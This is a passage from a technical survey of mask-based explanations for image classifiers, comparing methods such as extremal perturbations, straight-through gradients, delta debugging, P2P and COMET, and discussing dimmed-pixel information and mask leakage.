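They then train a network to produce such masks, so that finding a mask for a new photograph needs no optimisation. The trained network can process more than a hundred images a second. Training uses 250,000 ImageNet photographs for each classifier. Half of the replacement images used in training are blurred copies and the rest are random colours with noise, which makes it harder for the network to exploit any one replacement.

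When the mask network always received the correct label, it learned to ignore the label and mask the dominant object. Dabkowski and Gal fixed this by supplying a false label 30% of the time and rewarding an empty mask in those cases. Still, their mask network starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so it could produce a neat outline of a dog without learning much about which parts of the dog the classifier uses. The masks for AlexNet, an older and weaker classifier, were slightly larger than those for the other two classifiers. This is some evidence that the masks depend on the classifier, but it doesn't establish that each mask shows what the classifier uses.

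### Fixing the area in advance

The weight λ is hard to choose because nobody knows how many pixels a given rise in probability should justify. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fix the area instead. They search for the highest-scoring smooth mask that covers, say, 10% of the image, then repeat the search for other areas. The *extremal perturbation* is the mask with the smallest area that reaches a chosen score, by default the score of the full photograph.

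They enforce the area by sorting the mask values and comparing them with a list of zeros followed by ones. If two of six pixels should stay visible, the target list is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1). A mask with sorted values (0, 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9) adds up to 2, so an ordinary area penalty would be zero. Its squared distance from the target is 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.52, and most of this comes from the two pixels at 0.5. This comparison therefore controls the area and also pushes values towards 0 and 1.

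The penalty's weight starts at 300 and doubles twice during the 1,600 steps. The mask also has to be smooth. Fong and colleagues smooth it by taking a maximum over neighbouring values, which leaves a 1 at 1 and lets the values around it fall off gradually. Ordinary smoothing would reduce a lone 1 by averaging it with its neighbours. Kolek and colleagues describe the resulting masks as extremely smooth. The method can therefore miss a sufficient subset that is thin or scattered.

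The extremal mask is by definition the smallest that reaches the target score, but the algorithm isn't guaranteed to find it, because gradient descent can get stuck and the standard search tries only six areas, from 5% to 80%. For 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the area grew towards the extremal one. This is consistent with the earlier examples in which adding pixels removes a label, because each larger mask here is optimised anew, not made by adding arbitrary pixels to the smaller one. To compare their results with heat maps, Fong and colleagues add up the masks for several areas and blur the sum, which produces a soft saliency map.

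### One coin for each pixel

Another approach keeps the masks discrete but makes them random. Each pixel i gets a probability θᵢ of staying visible, and the method optimises the probabilities. Chang and colleagues treat the pixels as independent Bernoulli variables, which are coin flips with their own odds. Written for the sufficient region, the problem is

minimise over θ: E[ −s(masked image) + λ·Σmᵢ ], with each mᵢ drawn as 1 with probability θᵢ

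Here s is the log-odds of the label, log p − log(1 − p). With the other probabilities fixed, the expected value is linear in θᵢ, so at least one best solution has every θᵢ at 0 or 1 and is therefore a discrete mask, unlike the relaxed problem's optimum at 0.25. Chang and colleagues lose this property in practice when they add a smoothness penalty and enlarge a 56 by 56 grid, because neighbouring pixels then no longer have independent probabilities.

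The exact gradient for θᵢ is the average loss when pixel i is visible minus the average loss when it is hidden. Measuring this separately for 50,176 pixels would take far too many runs. A gradient computed by a backward pass is cheap, but it can't pass through a coin flip. The *Concrete* distribution, also known as *Gumbel-Softmax*, replaces the flip with a smooth formula:

mᵢ = σ( [ log(θᵢ/(1 − θᵢ)) + log(u/(1 − u)) ] / τ )

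The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) maps any number to between 0 and 1, u is a random number between 0 and 1, and τ is a *temperature*. If θᵢ = 0.7 and u = 0.4, the bracket equals 0.44. The mask value is then 0.61 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1. Rounding the mask value gives 1 whenever u is above 0.3, which happens 70% of the time, matching θᵢ.

The randomness now comes from u, so the backward pass can compute how mᵢ changes with θᵢ. The resulting gradient is correct for slightly soft masks but *biased* for discrete ones, meaning that it is wrong on average. Lowering the temperature τ reduces this bias, but most draws then give gradients near zero and a few give very large ones. Chang and colleagues use τ = 0.1.

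A *straight-through gradient* is cruder. The forward pass uses the hard value, 0 or 1, and the backward pass computes the gradient as if that value were θ. The resulting estimate can be biased. For one pixel with score f(m), the expected score is θ·f(1) + (1 − θ)·f(0), so its true gradient is f(1) − f(0). The straight-through method uses the slope of f at the sampled value of m. If f(m) = m², the true gradient is always 1, but the slope is 0 at m = 0 and 2 at m = 1, so the estimate averages 2θ. At θ = 0.1, that average is 0.2, a fifth of the true gradient.

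The straight-through gradient can also have the wrong sign. Let f(m) = −4m³ + 6m² − m. The score is 0 with the pixel hidden and 1 with it visible, so the pixel should stay. But the score dips slightly as the pixel begins to appear and rises slightly above 1 just before it is fully visible, so the slope is −1 at both ends. Every straight-through step then pushes θ down, and the method discards the pixel. The bias disappears only when the slopes average to f(1) − f(0), as they do for a linear score. This is not guaranteed for deep networks, whose training images rarely contain half-blended pixels.

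Because each draw is a discrete mask, Chang and colleagues can fill its holes with their generative model. The procedure uses 300 batches of masks and takes about a minute per image. On 1,971 photographs, they measured how much of the region with θ above 0.5 fell outside a hand-drawn box around the object. The strongest generative model left the least outside. They use the amount outside the box as a proxy for artefacts, although the region would also extend outside the box if the classifier relied on background such as grass.

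In a further test on 1,533 photographs, they replaced pixels in order of θ and counted how many it took to suppress the label. Their method needed the fewest when the same generative model replaced the pixels. They acknowledge that using the same model could favour their maps, but report that versions with weaker generative models also beat the blur and random-colour versions.

### Pushing values towards 0 and 1

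Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, combine a straight-through gradient with an explicit penalty on intermediate values:

Σ |mᵢ − mᵢ²| = Σ mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)

The penalty for each pixel is 0.25 at m = 0.5 and zero at m = 0 or 1. It pushes a value of 0.6 toward 1 and a value of 0.4 toward 0, regardless of how that pixel affects the classifier, so a small early difference can become permanent. For each photograph, Suhail and colleagues train a small network from scratch to produce the mask, which they say takes seconds. They train it to preserve the label, the full list of probabilities and the classifier's internal activations. Other terms keep the mask small and smooth, and a robustness term is meant to keep the label unchanged when random noise fills the hidden area.

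This gives seven weights to set. In five comparisons with Grad-CAM, the weight on area ranges from 5.3 to 80 and the weight on robustness from 2 to 25. Suhail and colleagues present the adjustable weights as a benefit, since a user can ask for a more or less compact explanation of the same decision. But the size of a mask then depends as much on the settings as on the classifier. For example, leaving out the area term expands the mask to the whole object.

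Most of Suhail and colleagues' results are single examples. For a photograph of an Entlebucher dog, the mask kept about 5% of the pixels and raised a ResNet-18's confidence from 0.26 to 0.53. Another mask included a dog's leash as well as the dog, which they interpret as a shortcut the network had learned. That may be right, but the mask changes with the weights, so it would help to check whether the leash stays in the mask across several settings. They leave formal guarantees of minimality to future work.

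Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, get nearly binary masks without such a penalty. Their method, SEAMS, gives each pixel a positive number uᵢ and computes

mᵢ = clip( α·uᵢ / mean(u), 0, 1 )

Clipping sets anything above 1 to 1. The method learns α, the mean mask value before clipping, and penalizes larger values of it. Raising one uᵢ raises the mean of u, which lowers the mask values of all the other pixels. With four pixels and α = 0.25, equal values of u give each pixel a mask value of 0.25, while values of 9.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The formula therefore doesn't force a binary mask, but Trędowicz and colleagues find that the masks usually end with only a narrow band of intermediate values.

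The hidden area contains a mixture of a strong blur and a heavily distorted copy of the same photograph. SEAMS then adjusts the mask so that the model's output on this composite stays close to its output on the original. The output can be one label's probability or an internal representation.

Two common scores are based on ranking pixels by their mask values. *Insertion* reveals the highest-ranked pixels first on a grey background and averages the label's probability along the way, so a higher score is better. *Deletion* hides the highest-ranked pixels first, so a lower score is better. SEAMS scored 0.822 on insertion and 0.257 on deletion with ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, and 0.775 and 0.258 with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network.

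Trędowicz and colleagues compared SEAMS with other methods on larger transformers. In one test, they kept the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest by interpolating between them. On ViT-B/16, the label's average probability was 74.2% for SEAMS, 56.4% for the best competing method and 23.7% for extremal perturbations. In a control experiment on the smaller ViT-S/16, a random scatter of 10% of the pixels preserved 51.6% of the probability, against 58.8% for SEAMS, because interpolation can largely rebuild a picture from evenly spread samples. This makes such figures harder to interpret.

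SEAMS did less well when the test removed the most important pixels first and interpolated over them. On ViT-B/16 it came fourth, with an average probability of 39.7% against 23.2% for the two best methods. One would expect this from a search for sufficient evidence. In an image of a basket of strawberries, for example, the mask may cover only one or two, and hiding those leaves plenty of others visible.

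Like other masks, those from SEAMS depend on what replaces the pixels outside them. Over ten photographs, the average probability of the label was 0.934 with blur outside the mask and 0.682 with grey. For a spaniel, the probabilities were 0.932 and 0.341. Trędowicz and colleagues accept that the gap measures how much the mask relies on the blurred context.

### Removing patches one at a time

Search methods need no gradient with respect to the mask. They hide part of the image, run the classifier and look at the result. Brandon Carter and colleagues introduced one such method, *sufficient input subsets*, in 2019. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) describes it as removing input features iteratively until the confidence drops.

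A small example shows how much computation this kind of backward removal takes. Suppose six patches of a photograph contribute to the score for "dog": ear 0.40, muzzle 0.35, chest 0.15, lawn 0.05, sky 0.03 and fence 0.02. The classifier returns "dog" if the visible patches' contributions add up to at least 0.7. In each round, the search hides each remaining patch in turn, then permanently removes the one whose absence lowers the score least.

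| Round | Runs of the classifier | Patch removed | Score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | fence | 0.98 |
| 2 | 5 | sky | 0.95 |
| 3 | 4 | lawn | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3 | chest | 0.75 |
| 5 | 2 | none | 0.75 |

In the fifth round, hiding the ear leaves 0.35 and hiding the muzzle leaves 0.40, so the search keeps both. It returns {ear, muzzle} after 20 runs, or 21 counting the initial run on the full photograph. For n patches, the rounds take at most n(n + 1)/2 runs, which is 1,225 for 49 patches and about 1.26 billion for 50,176 separate pixels, so such searches usually work on units larger than a pixel.

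*Delta debugging* saves classifier runs by trying to remove whole groups of patches at once. Programmers devised it to shrink an input that crashes a program to the few parts that cause the crash. Here, it shrinks an image to a few patches that preserve the label. The search splits the patches into two groups and hides each in turn. If the label stays the same, the search permanently removes the hidden group and starts again on the remaining patches. If it can't remove either group, it splits the patches into smaller groups.

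With the patches in the order ear, muzzle, chest, lawn, sky, fence, hiding the first three loses the label, but hiding the last three doesn't. It takes two more runs to remove the chest and another two to confirm that the ear and muzzle must both stay, for a total of seven including the initial run. If the ear comes first and the muzzle last, with lawn, chest, sky and fence between them, the total rises to 15 because neither half can be removed at the start.

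Both searches end with a *1-minimal* set, from which no single patch can be removed without losing the label. This is weaker than the subset-minimality that Kelly and Chockler require, because in a classifier that isn't monotonic, removing any one patch might lose the label while removing two together keeps it.

### Searching inside the network

Khadka and colleagues apply delta debugging to internal units instead of pixels. In a convolutional network, the units are the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. In a vision transformer, they are the patch tokens (lists of numbers that represent small squares of the image) entering the final block. Setting a unit to zero removes it, so the method doesn't have to replace removed pixels with black, blur or noise. Each test also runs only the last part of the network. M units take around M log M tests in favourable cases and up to M² in the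 worst.

In networks with a simple final layer, each unit adds a fixed amount to every label's score. Khadka and colleagues test each unit only once in such networks and state that the result is still 1-minimal. That seems to hold only if no unit counts against the label. Suppose three units contribute +1, +2 and −2.5 to the lead of "dog" over "wolf", for a total of 0.5. Removing the first unit would change the lead to −0.5 and removing the second would change it to −1.5, so both are kept. The third is removed, which raises the lead to 3. The first unit could now be removed too, because the second alone gives a lead of 2, but a single pass doesn't test it again.

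Twenty sufficient tokens don't correspond to twenty sufficient squares of the photograph, because each patch token in the final block has already exchanged information with all the others in earlier blocks, and DD-CAM's search never removes the token that summarises the whole image. DD-CAM also ends with a heat map, since it weights the selected units by how much each affects the label's score, averages them and enlarges the result.

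Khadka and colleagues measured how far a classifier's confidence fell when the highlighted image replaced the original, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs. For vision transformers, the average drop was 0.083 for DD-CAM, 0.138 for the best competing method and 0.785 for Grad-CAM. For convolutional networks with a simple final layer, the average drop was 0.139 for DD-CAM and 0.153 for Grad-CAM, but DD-CAM took about 64 times as long.

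ReX, the tool behind Kelly and Chockler's sufficient explanations, splits the image into a few random rectangles, runs the classifier with different combinations of them hidden, and estimates each rectangle's degree of responsibility for the label. It then splits the responsible rectangles further. It repeats this process from other random splits and averages the results to rank the pixels by responsibility. Finally, it reveals pixels in that order until the classifier gives the original label again.

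The last step ensures that the revealed set is sufficient for the chosen replacement value, but not that it is minimal. In the earlier example, the classifier fires on patch A, or on B and C together, so all three patches have a responsibility of 1/2. If the ranking puts B first and A second, the search stops at {A, B}, although A alone is sufficient.

### Cost, guarantees and settings

The table compares the methods as their developers ran them. The times come from different computers and classifiers, so only large differences mean much.

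| Method | Cost per image | Guarantee for the final mask | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi | 300 gradient steps | None after thresholding | Pixel price, smoothness, grid size, replacement, cutoff |
| Dabkowski and Gal | Under 0.01 seconds, after training on 250,000 images | None | Four weights, mask network, cutoff |
| Fong and colleagues | 1,600 steps for each area | Area close to the target | Areas to try, smoothness, target score |
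| Chang and colleagues | About a minute | None after thresholding | Pixel price, temperature, generative model |
| EXP-CAM | Seconds | None | Seven weights, changed for each image |
| SEAMS | 5 to 50 seconds | None | Price of the budget, replacement, number of steps |
| Backward removal | Up to n(n + 1)/2 runs | Sufficient and 1-minimal | Patches, replacement, required score |
| ReX | Many runs, depending on the number of random splits | Sufficient | Random splits, replacement |
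| DD-CAM | About M log M to M² partial runs | Sufficient and 1-minimal in internal units, except possibly in the single-pass version | Choice of layer |

More optimisation steps don't always improve a mask's score. On 100 photographs, SEAMS kept 79.6% of the label's probability in the top-10% test after 50 steps and 73.1% after 500. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that longer optimisation makes the mask sparser, so it ranks fewer pixels, but the test always keeps a tenth of the image.

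Gradient methods and search methods also work well together. A soft mask gives an order in which to reveal pixels, and revealing them until the label returns produces a discrete mask that has passed the test. If adding pixels could never remove a label, binary search would find the smallest cutoff that restores the label in about 16 runs of the classifier. With real classifiers, adding pixels can remove the label, so binary search may miss a smaller cutoff.

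## Does a dimmed pixel still inform the classifier?

On a black background, a soft mask value of 0.1 dims pixel values of 200 and 100 to 20 and 10. Both pixels look almost black to a person, but a network can undo the change with a weight ten times larger. A weight of 5 turns the dimmed values into 100 and 50, the same results that a weight of 0.5 gives for the original values, so every later layer receives the same numbers as before.

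Dimming pixels towards grey instead of black still preserves their information. With a mask value of 0.1 and a replacement value of 120, pixels of 200 and 100 become 128 and 118, and multiplying by 10 and subtracting 1,080 recovers the originals. On a black background, rounding to whole numbers would lose some detail, since 200 and 203 would both become 20, but networks work with decimals. Uneven dimming is harder to undo, because a value of 20 could be 200 dimmed to 0.1 or 100 dimmed to 0.2. However, most methods penalise sudden changes in the mask, so neighbouring pixels dim by similar amounts and the edges and textures between them survive.

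Vandenhirtz and Vogt use binary masks in P2P because, they argue, a continuous mask hides content from the eye without removing any of it from the numbers the network processes.

The argument is strongest for built-in masks, because the predictor trains on dimmed images and can learn larger weights to compensate. A finished classifier can't adapt, so if it is linear, dimming a pixel to 0.1 cuts that pixel's contribution to a tenth, as the mask suggests. A deep classifier may respond more strongly than that to faint content, even without adapting.

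Joint training can favor dimming pixels over selecting them. The usual L1 size penalty adds up the mask values, so a mask of 0.2 everywhere gets the same penalty as one that keeps a fifth of the pixels at full brightness and removes the rest. The predictor can undo the dimming by making its weights five times larger, which lets it use the whole photograph. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* rejects the L1 penalty for this reason.

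### What noise changes

Dimming does remove information if the masked image also contains random noise, because a larger weight amplifies the noise as much as the signal. Information theory has a formula for the simplest case, in which the signal and the noise both follow a bell curve:

information per pixel = ½ · log₂(1 + signal/noise) bits

Suppose the replacement value is random noise with the same variance as the photograph. A mask value of m then leaves a signal-to-noise ratio of m²/(1 − m)², where the signal is the variance of the dimmed pixel values and the noise is the variance of what the mask adds.

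| Mask value | Signal/noise | Bits per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81 | 3.18 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.009 |

With a constant replacement value, the noise is zero, so the formula sets no upper limit on the information a pixel can carry at any mask value above 0. Only the computer's numerical precision limits it.

The figures in the table apply to single pixels, but a network can combine many. If a 16 by 16 patch of lawn has one uniform colour, averaging its 256 pixels divides the noise variance by 256. At a mask value of 0.1, this raises the ratio from 0.012 to about 3.2, which gives roughly one bit about the patch's brightness, about enough to tell a light patch from a dark one. Noise therefore destroys fine texture much more thoroughly than large areas of colour.

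*Spatial Attention Noise Masking* replaces hidden pixels with this kind of noise. A mask network produces values between 0 and 1, and a ResNet-18 classifies both the masked and the unmasked photograph. The two networks train together on a loss with five equally weighted terms. Two terms reward correct labels for the two versions, a third keeps the classifier's internal representations of them similar, and a fourth makes the mask smooth. The fifth compares the distribution of mask values to a target beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 0.5, which is highest near 0 and 1.

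The paper describes the intended mask as nearly binary with soft edges. But a mask that matched the target exactly would have about 51% of its values below 0.1, about 10% above 0.9 and 39% in between. Much of the hiding of content is therefore due to the noise.

To keep masked images similar to ordinary ones, the method gives the noise the same mean and standard deviation as the whole photograph. This slightly weakens the guarantee, because the noise still carries the photograph's overall brightness and contrast even where the mask is exactly 0. If the software computes the mean and standard deviation separately for each colour channel, a photograph that is mostly lawn would produce greenish noise.

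Information bottleneck attribution, a post hoc method from 2020, adds noise to a network's internal features instead of the image. It searches for the noisiest features that still support the label and measures each location's importance in bits, so its graded map has a definite unit, unlike most heat maps.

However, limiting information doesn't guarantee a useful selection. Vandenhirtz and Vogt tested InfoMask, a built-in method that applies an information penalty to a mask over individual pixels. It reached 94.69% accuracy on ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, but they found that it chose pixels almost at random. Neighbouring pixels share so much information that a scattered selection was enough to classify the images.

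### P2P and COMET

P2P's selector outputs numbers for every pixel, and P2P averages them within each of about 100 superpixels to get a probability of keeping that superpixel. During training, Gumbel-Softmax sampling turns these probabilities into a mask. The selector also learns a three-number embedding for each superpixel. The dot product of two embeddings determines how strongly P2P tends to keep or drop the two superpixels together, so P2P can treat the parts of an object as a group.

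The predictor is a small vision transformer. P2P trains it to give the correct label while the expected visible share of the image, p̄, stays below a limit τ. The penalty is

−log(1 − p̄) if p̄ > τ, and 0 otherwise

With a limit of 0.2, an expected share of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.69, and a share of 0.19 incurs none. The share is measured in pixels, not superpixels, so favoring large superpixels gives no advantage.

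During training, P2P draws a new limit between 5% and 100% for every image and gives it to the selector. At test time, P2P raises the limit in steps until the predictor assigns any label a probability of at least 0.99, or 0.8 on ImageNet. If P2P instead required the label predicted from the full photograph, the limit would depend on pixels that the final mask hides.

The required certainty largely determines the size of the mask. On COCO-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, a threshold of 0.80 gave 82.91% accuracy with 21% of the image visible, and a threshold of 0.99 gave 89.53% accuracy with 42% visible.

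COMET is the main soft-mask competitor in the comparison. Zhang, Lee and Wang (2024), in *Comprehensive Attribution*, designed it to fix a different problem: selectors often highlight only part of the evidence, such as a duck's beak. They also wanted to prevent *interlocking*, in which an untrained selector keeps useless pixels, the predictor learns to rely on them, and training then favors selecting them again.

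COMET adds a third network, the detector, which trains on full photographs and then stays frozen. With S as the mask and q as the average pixel value of the dataset, the predictor receives S·x + (1 − S)·q and the detector receives the inverse image, (1 − S)·x + S·q. The selector and predictor minimise

predictor's loss − a · (detector's loss) + b · max(average(S) − t, 0)

The selector therefore does best when the predictor can identify the label and the detector can't. Zhang and colleagues use a = 5, b = 100 and t = 0.1.

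This objective gives COMET some protection against the dimming problem. A mask of 0.1 everywhere would keep the size penalty low, but the detector would receive the photograph at 90% strength and recognise it easily. The objective penalises the selector for any evidence that the detector can find in the hidden area. This protection covers only evidence that this detector recognises. The detector is frozen while the predictor keeps training, so the predictor can learn to use dimmed features that the detector ignores.

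Zhang and colleagues trained all the models from scratch. COMET reached 94.33% accuracy on ImageNet-9, against 91.16% for a standard ResNet-18, and 56.47% against 40.20% on NICO++, which has 60 classes. They suggest that removing irrelevant content helped. When they masked the highest-scoring 5% of pixels, COMET's accuracy on ImageNet-9 fell to 10.64%. Masking the top 5% according to Grad-CAM only reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy to 85.20%. COMET's highlighted pixels therefore seem to be necessary for its predictions. The test doesn't establish that they are sufficient, and the classifier may also be using information from dimmed pixels.

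### Inverting the mask

Vandenhirtz and Vogt gave every method the same pretrained selector and predictor designs and trained each with ten random seeds. For COMET, they used the loss in its published code because the one in the COMET paper performed much worse. They also tested a version of COMET that inverts the mask before the image reaches the classifier, so that the least important pixels become the brightest. The table gives accuracy in per cent. BAM Object is a semi-synthetic dataset of objects pasted onto unrelated scenes.

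| Dataset (share kept) | Full image | COMET | COMET inverted | P2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (20%) | 95.79 | 94.35 | 95.07 | 94.45 |
| COCO-10 (40%) | 89.36 | 88.43 | 87.98 | 89.53 |
| ImageNet (50%) | 71.22 | 70.90 | 69.70 | 68.70 |
| ImageNet-9 (30%) | 94.45 | 94.12 | 94.27 | 94.42 |
| BAM Object (20%) | 89.55 | 89.33 | 89.58 | 88.92 |

Inverting the mask barely changed COMET's accuracy. Accuracy fell by 0.45 points on COCO-10, less than the variation between training runs, and rose slightly on three of the five datasets. Vandenhirtz and Vogt conclude that COMET's predictions don't depend on its masks.

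The BAM result is the most informative, because nothing in the scene predicts the object. The inverted masks highlighted an area that overlapped with the object only a little more than a random selection would, yet the predictor was as accurate as a classifier given the full image. The predictor probably used the dimmed object. It may also have used the few object pixels that stayed bright, or the outline that the mask created around the object.

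Vandenhirtz and Vogt don't say whether they trained a separate classifier on the inverted images. If they did, the result shows that inverted soft masks leave enough information for classification, but not that COMET's usual predictor relies on the dimmed pixels. If the same predictor handled both versions, it could recognize the object whether it was bright or dim, which is stronger evidence against the mask as an explanation.

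The inversion result is compatible with the removal test by Zhang and colleagues. Their test masks the top pixels completely, whereas inverting a soft mask turns a value of 0.95 into 0.05, leaving the pixel faintly visible. A predictor that depends on the object would fail when the object is removed but could still classify the image correctly when it is only dimmed.

P2P's results on ImageNet suggest that removing pixels completely lowers accuracy. P2P scored 2.5 points below the full-image classifier and 2.2 points below COMET. Raising the required certainty to 0.99 brought its accuracy to 70.23%, but 73% of the image was then visible.

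### Is black a fair test?

Vandenhirtz and Vogt tested the dimmed pixels more directly with an insertion test on a black background, recording how often the classifier returned its original label. On COCO-10, COMET recovered its original prediction only about 60% of the time with the top 40% of pixels in place. Many of the labels seem to have depended on the other pixels, which a viewer would assume had been discarded.

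But COMET's predictor trained on photographs with dimmed backgrounds, not black ones, so some of the failures may come from unfamiliar input. P2P's predictor trained on black superpixels, which are similar to the test images. Vandenhirtz and Vogt argue that retraining is unnecessary because every method in the test trained on masked images. This argument is weak for COMET because its training masks left most of the hidden content in place.

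Their better reply is that if black pixels simply confused COMET, blacking out the most important pixels first should also change its label quickly, but the label changed slowly. This makes confusion less likely to be the main explanation, although the two tests aren't equally unfamiliar to COMET, because one starts with an almost entirely black image and the other with almost no black.

The removal test that favours COMET has a similar weakness. When Zhang and colleagues masked the top 20% of pixels, accuracy fell to 2.07%. ImageNet-9 has nine equally common test classes, so guessing would score 11%. Something in the altered images led the predictor to favour wrong labels, so missing evidence alone doesn't explain the drop.

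A cleaner test would change only the dimmed content and keep the mask and brightness fixed, for example by replacing a dimmed lawn with an equally dim beach from another photograph. The image would resemble COMET's training images, and if the predicted label often changed, the dimmed pixels must have influenced the classifier.

### Soft masks that are almost binary

Dimming matters less if few pixels are dimmed. Phang and colleagues trained networks to produce soft masks for ImageNet photographs and found that most mask values were already close to 0 or 1. They concluded that making masks explicitly discrete would bring little benefit.

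The discrete versions had a higher localisation error, which is the percentage of photographs in which a box around the mask fails to match the box a person drew around the object. The error rose from 39.4% to 42.9% with a fixed classifier, and from 33.6% to 38.1% with classifiers that kept training on masked images. Both versions used the same generative model to fill the hidden areas, so the replacement value doesn't explain the difference.

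The settings might explain some of it, because Phang and colleagues tried several temperatures for the discrete masks but kept the size and smoothness penalties they had tuned for soft ones. With the fixed classifier, the average mask value rose from 42% to 56%, which suggests that the size penalty no longer had the same effect. But the F1 score, one measure of overlap with the drawn boxes, improved in that case from 55.7 to 59.7.

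A mask value close to 0 still leaves some information in the image. At 0.02, pixels of 200 and 100 become 4 and 2, which a network could restore with a weight fifty times larger. A fixed classifier has no such weight and will probably miss them. Phang and colleagues note that classifiers that keep training can learn to classify unnaturally masked images. They also warn that maps made with such classifiers show regions that might matter to any classifier, and may explain a particular one poorly.

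Localisation error can't detect whether the predictor uses dimmed pixels. Suppose a dog fills 30% of a photograph, and a soft mask gives the dog 0.9 and the lawn 0.1. The average mask value, which Phang and colleagues use as their threshold, is 0.34. Thresholding therefore removes the lawn, and the box would fit the dog perfectly. The predictor, however, still receives the lawn at a tenth of its strength and may base its answer on it.

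A faithful discrete mask can also score badly on localisation if the classifier relies on background such as grass. The results of Phang and colleagues are therefore good evidence that soft masks are easier than discrete masks to train into the shape of an object, but they provide little evidence about whether the classifier ignores what the masks dim.

### Masks inside the network

Some models mask a network's internal features instead of the photograph. When the mask removes a feature, other features may already contain its information, as with the tokens that DD-CAM selects. In a convolutional network, after ten layers of 3 by 3 filters, each value depends on a 21 by 21 square of the input, and downsampling widens the square.

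Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured this spreading within a single object. They divided birds and faces into parts and trained simple linear classifiers to predict attributes, such as the shape of a bird's bill, from the features of one part. *Part specificity* is the accuracy from the correct part minus the average accuracy from the other parts. If the other parts' features, such as a wing's, predict the bill's shape almost as well as the head's features do, the score is close to zero.

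A low part specificity score could also result from correlated attributes, since a bird with a black head often has black wings. To separate the two causes, Aniraj and colleagues compared *late masking*, which runs the network on the whole image and then selects the features of one part, with *early masking*, which blocks all exchange between parts from the first layer onward. For DINOv3, a recent vision transformer, part specificity rose from 0.019 with late masking to 0.070 with early masking on birds, and from 0.036 to 0.266 on faces.

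All seven networks tested both ways showed the same pattern. The paper puts the difference at about three times for birds and ten times for faces, but it ranged from 1.2 to 3.7 times for birds and from about 4 to 15 times for faces. Much of what a late mask appears to isolate therefore comes from elsewhere in the object.

Their remedy is to process the image twice, first to find the parts and then to run a transformer on each part separately. For the second stage, they tried hard masks, soft masks that let a weak signal pass between parts, and hard masks with straight-through gradients taken from the soft masks. For chest X-rays, the score is the share of cases in which the part that best predicts a finding overlaps the area radiologists marked.

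| Second stage | Part specificity, birds | Part specificity, faces | Overlap, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.035 | 0.017 | 0.58 |
| Hard | 0.052 | 0.163 | 0.56 |
| Straight-through | 0.056 | 0.167 | 0.76 |
| Soft | 0.046 | 0.167 | 0.28 |

The X-ray result is the closest thing to a controlled test of dimming. Faint signals from other parts reach the soft version's output, and they are a more likely cause of its failure than the one Aniraj and colleagues propose, which is gradients flowing across the boundaries between parts. The straight-through version also uses soft gradients, but those faint signals don't reach its output, and it did best.

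The results in the other columns are less clear. On faces, soft masks tied with straight-through masks, and on X-rays, hard masks did slightly worse than no second stage. Training seems to need the gradients of a soft mask even when the output should depend on a hard one. The second stage also roughly doubles the computation.

*AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) applies binary masks to the internal features of convolutional networks. At several stages of the network, a small module selects which cells of the feature grid to keep, and AIM sets the others to zero. It then enlarges the coarser grids, adds them to the finer ones and classifies from the result. On difficult datasets, training gradually lowers the target share of active cells from 100% to 35% or 25%. Alshami and colleagues summarise the benefit as "what you see causes what you get", meaning that the mask shows the features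 that produce the prediction.

The AIM paper reports higher accuracy on datasets such as Waterbirds, in which the background predicts the bird during training but misleads the classifier at test time. This is good evidence that AIM relies less on backgrounds. The paper's main measure of interpretability, the share of an attribution map that falls on the object, is another measure of localisation.

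The slogan is true of the features, because a cell at zero contributes nothing to the final sum, but that doesn't make it true of the photograph. With a 224 by 224 input, each cell in a 7 by 7 grid lines up with a square of 32 by 32 pixels but responds to a much larger area. AIM could therefore keep only the cells over a bird and still use the water around it. The measurements by Aniraj and colleagues come from transformers, so they don't show how much this happens in AIM. Blacking out the pixels beneath the discarded cells and running the whole network again would be one way to test this.

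## Can the mask itself give away the answer?

A predictor that receives a masked image can detect which areas are hidden as well as what remains visible. If a selector processes the whole image before placing the mask, it can encode the class in the position of the visible pixels. This is called *mask leakage*, and the usual objective rewards it when the selector and predictor train together.

### A code with ten positions

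Suppose the images show handwritten digits from 0 to 9, the replacement value is grey, and training penalises every visible pixel. The selector could learn to recognise the digit by itself and then keep one pixel in the top row: the first for a 0, the second for a 1, and so on up to the tenth for a 9. The predictor would then only need to learn ten rules, such as "if the fourth pixel is visible, answer 3".

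The top row is usually blank, so the visible pixel is black whatever the digit. Although the mask is discrete and the predictor receives no other pixel, the mask doesn't show which strokes identified the digit, because the selector did the classifying.

Such a code can arise without anyone designing it, because training adjusts both networks to raise the same score. If the selector happens to favour one position for 3s, the predictor can learn the connection, and further training strengthens it.

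The jointly trained systems L2X and INVASE draw their masks differently. L2X's selector scores every pixel, and L2X uses the scores to draw k random samples from a Concrete distribution, where k is the limit on visible pixels. Each sample puts nearly all its weight on one pixel. L2X takes the largest value at each position as the mask and multiplies the image by it. INVASE gives each pixel its own probability of staying visible and draws a fully discrete mask, so the number of visible pixels can differ between images. Training makes a mask more likely if it led to a good prediction compared with that of a third network, which classifies the full image, so INVASE doesn't need a gradient through the draws.

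Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on MNIST with a limit of one pixel per image. It classified 96.0% of the test digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for an ordinary network that received all 784 pixels. The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits, so the pixel's position must have carried most of the information.

L2X hides pixels by multiplying them by 0. If the software also stores the black background as 0, a visible background pixel looks the same as a hidden one, so the selector can signal the answer only by selecting a pixel on the digit. A selection that lies on the object can therefore still be a code for the answer.

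### Why one pixel is enough

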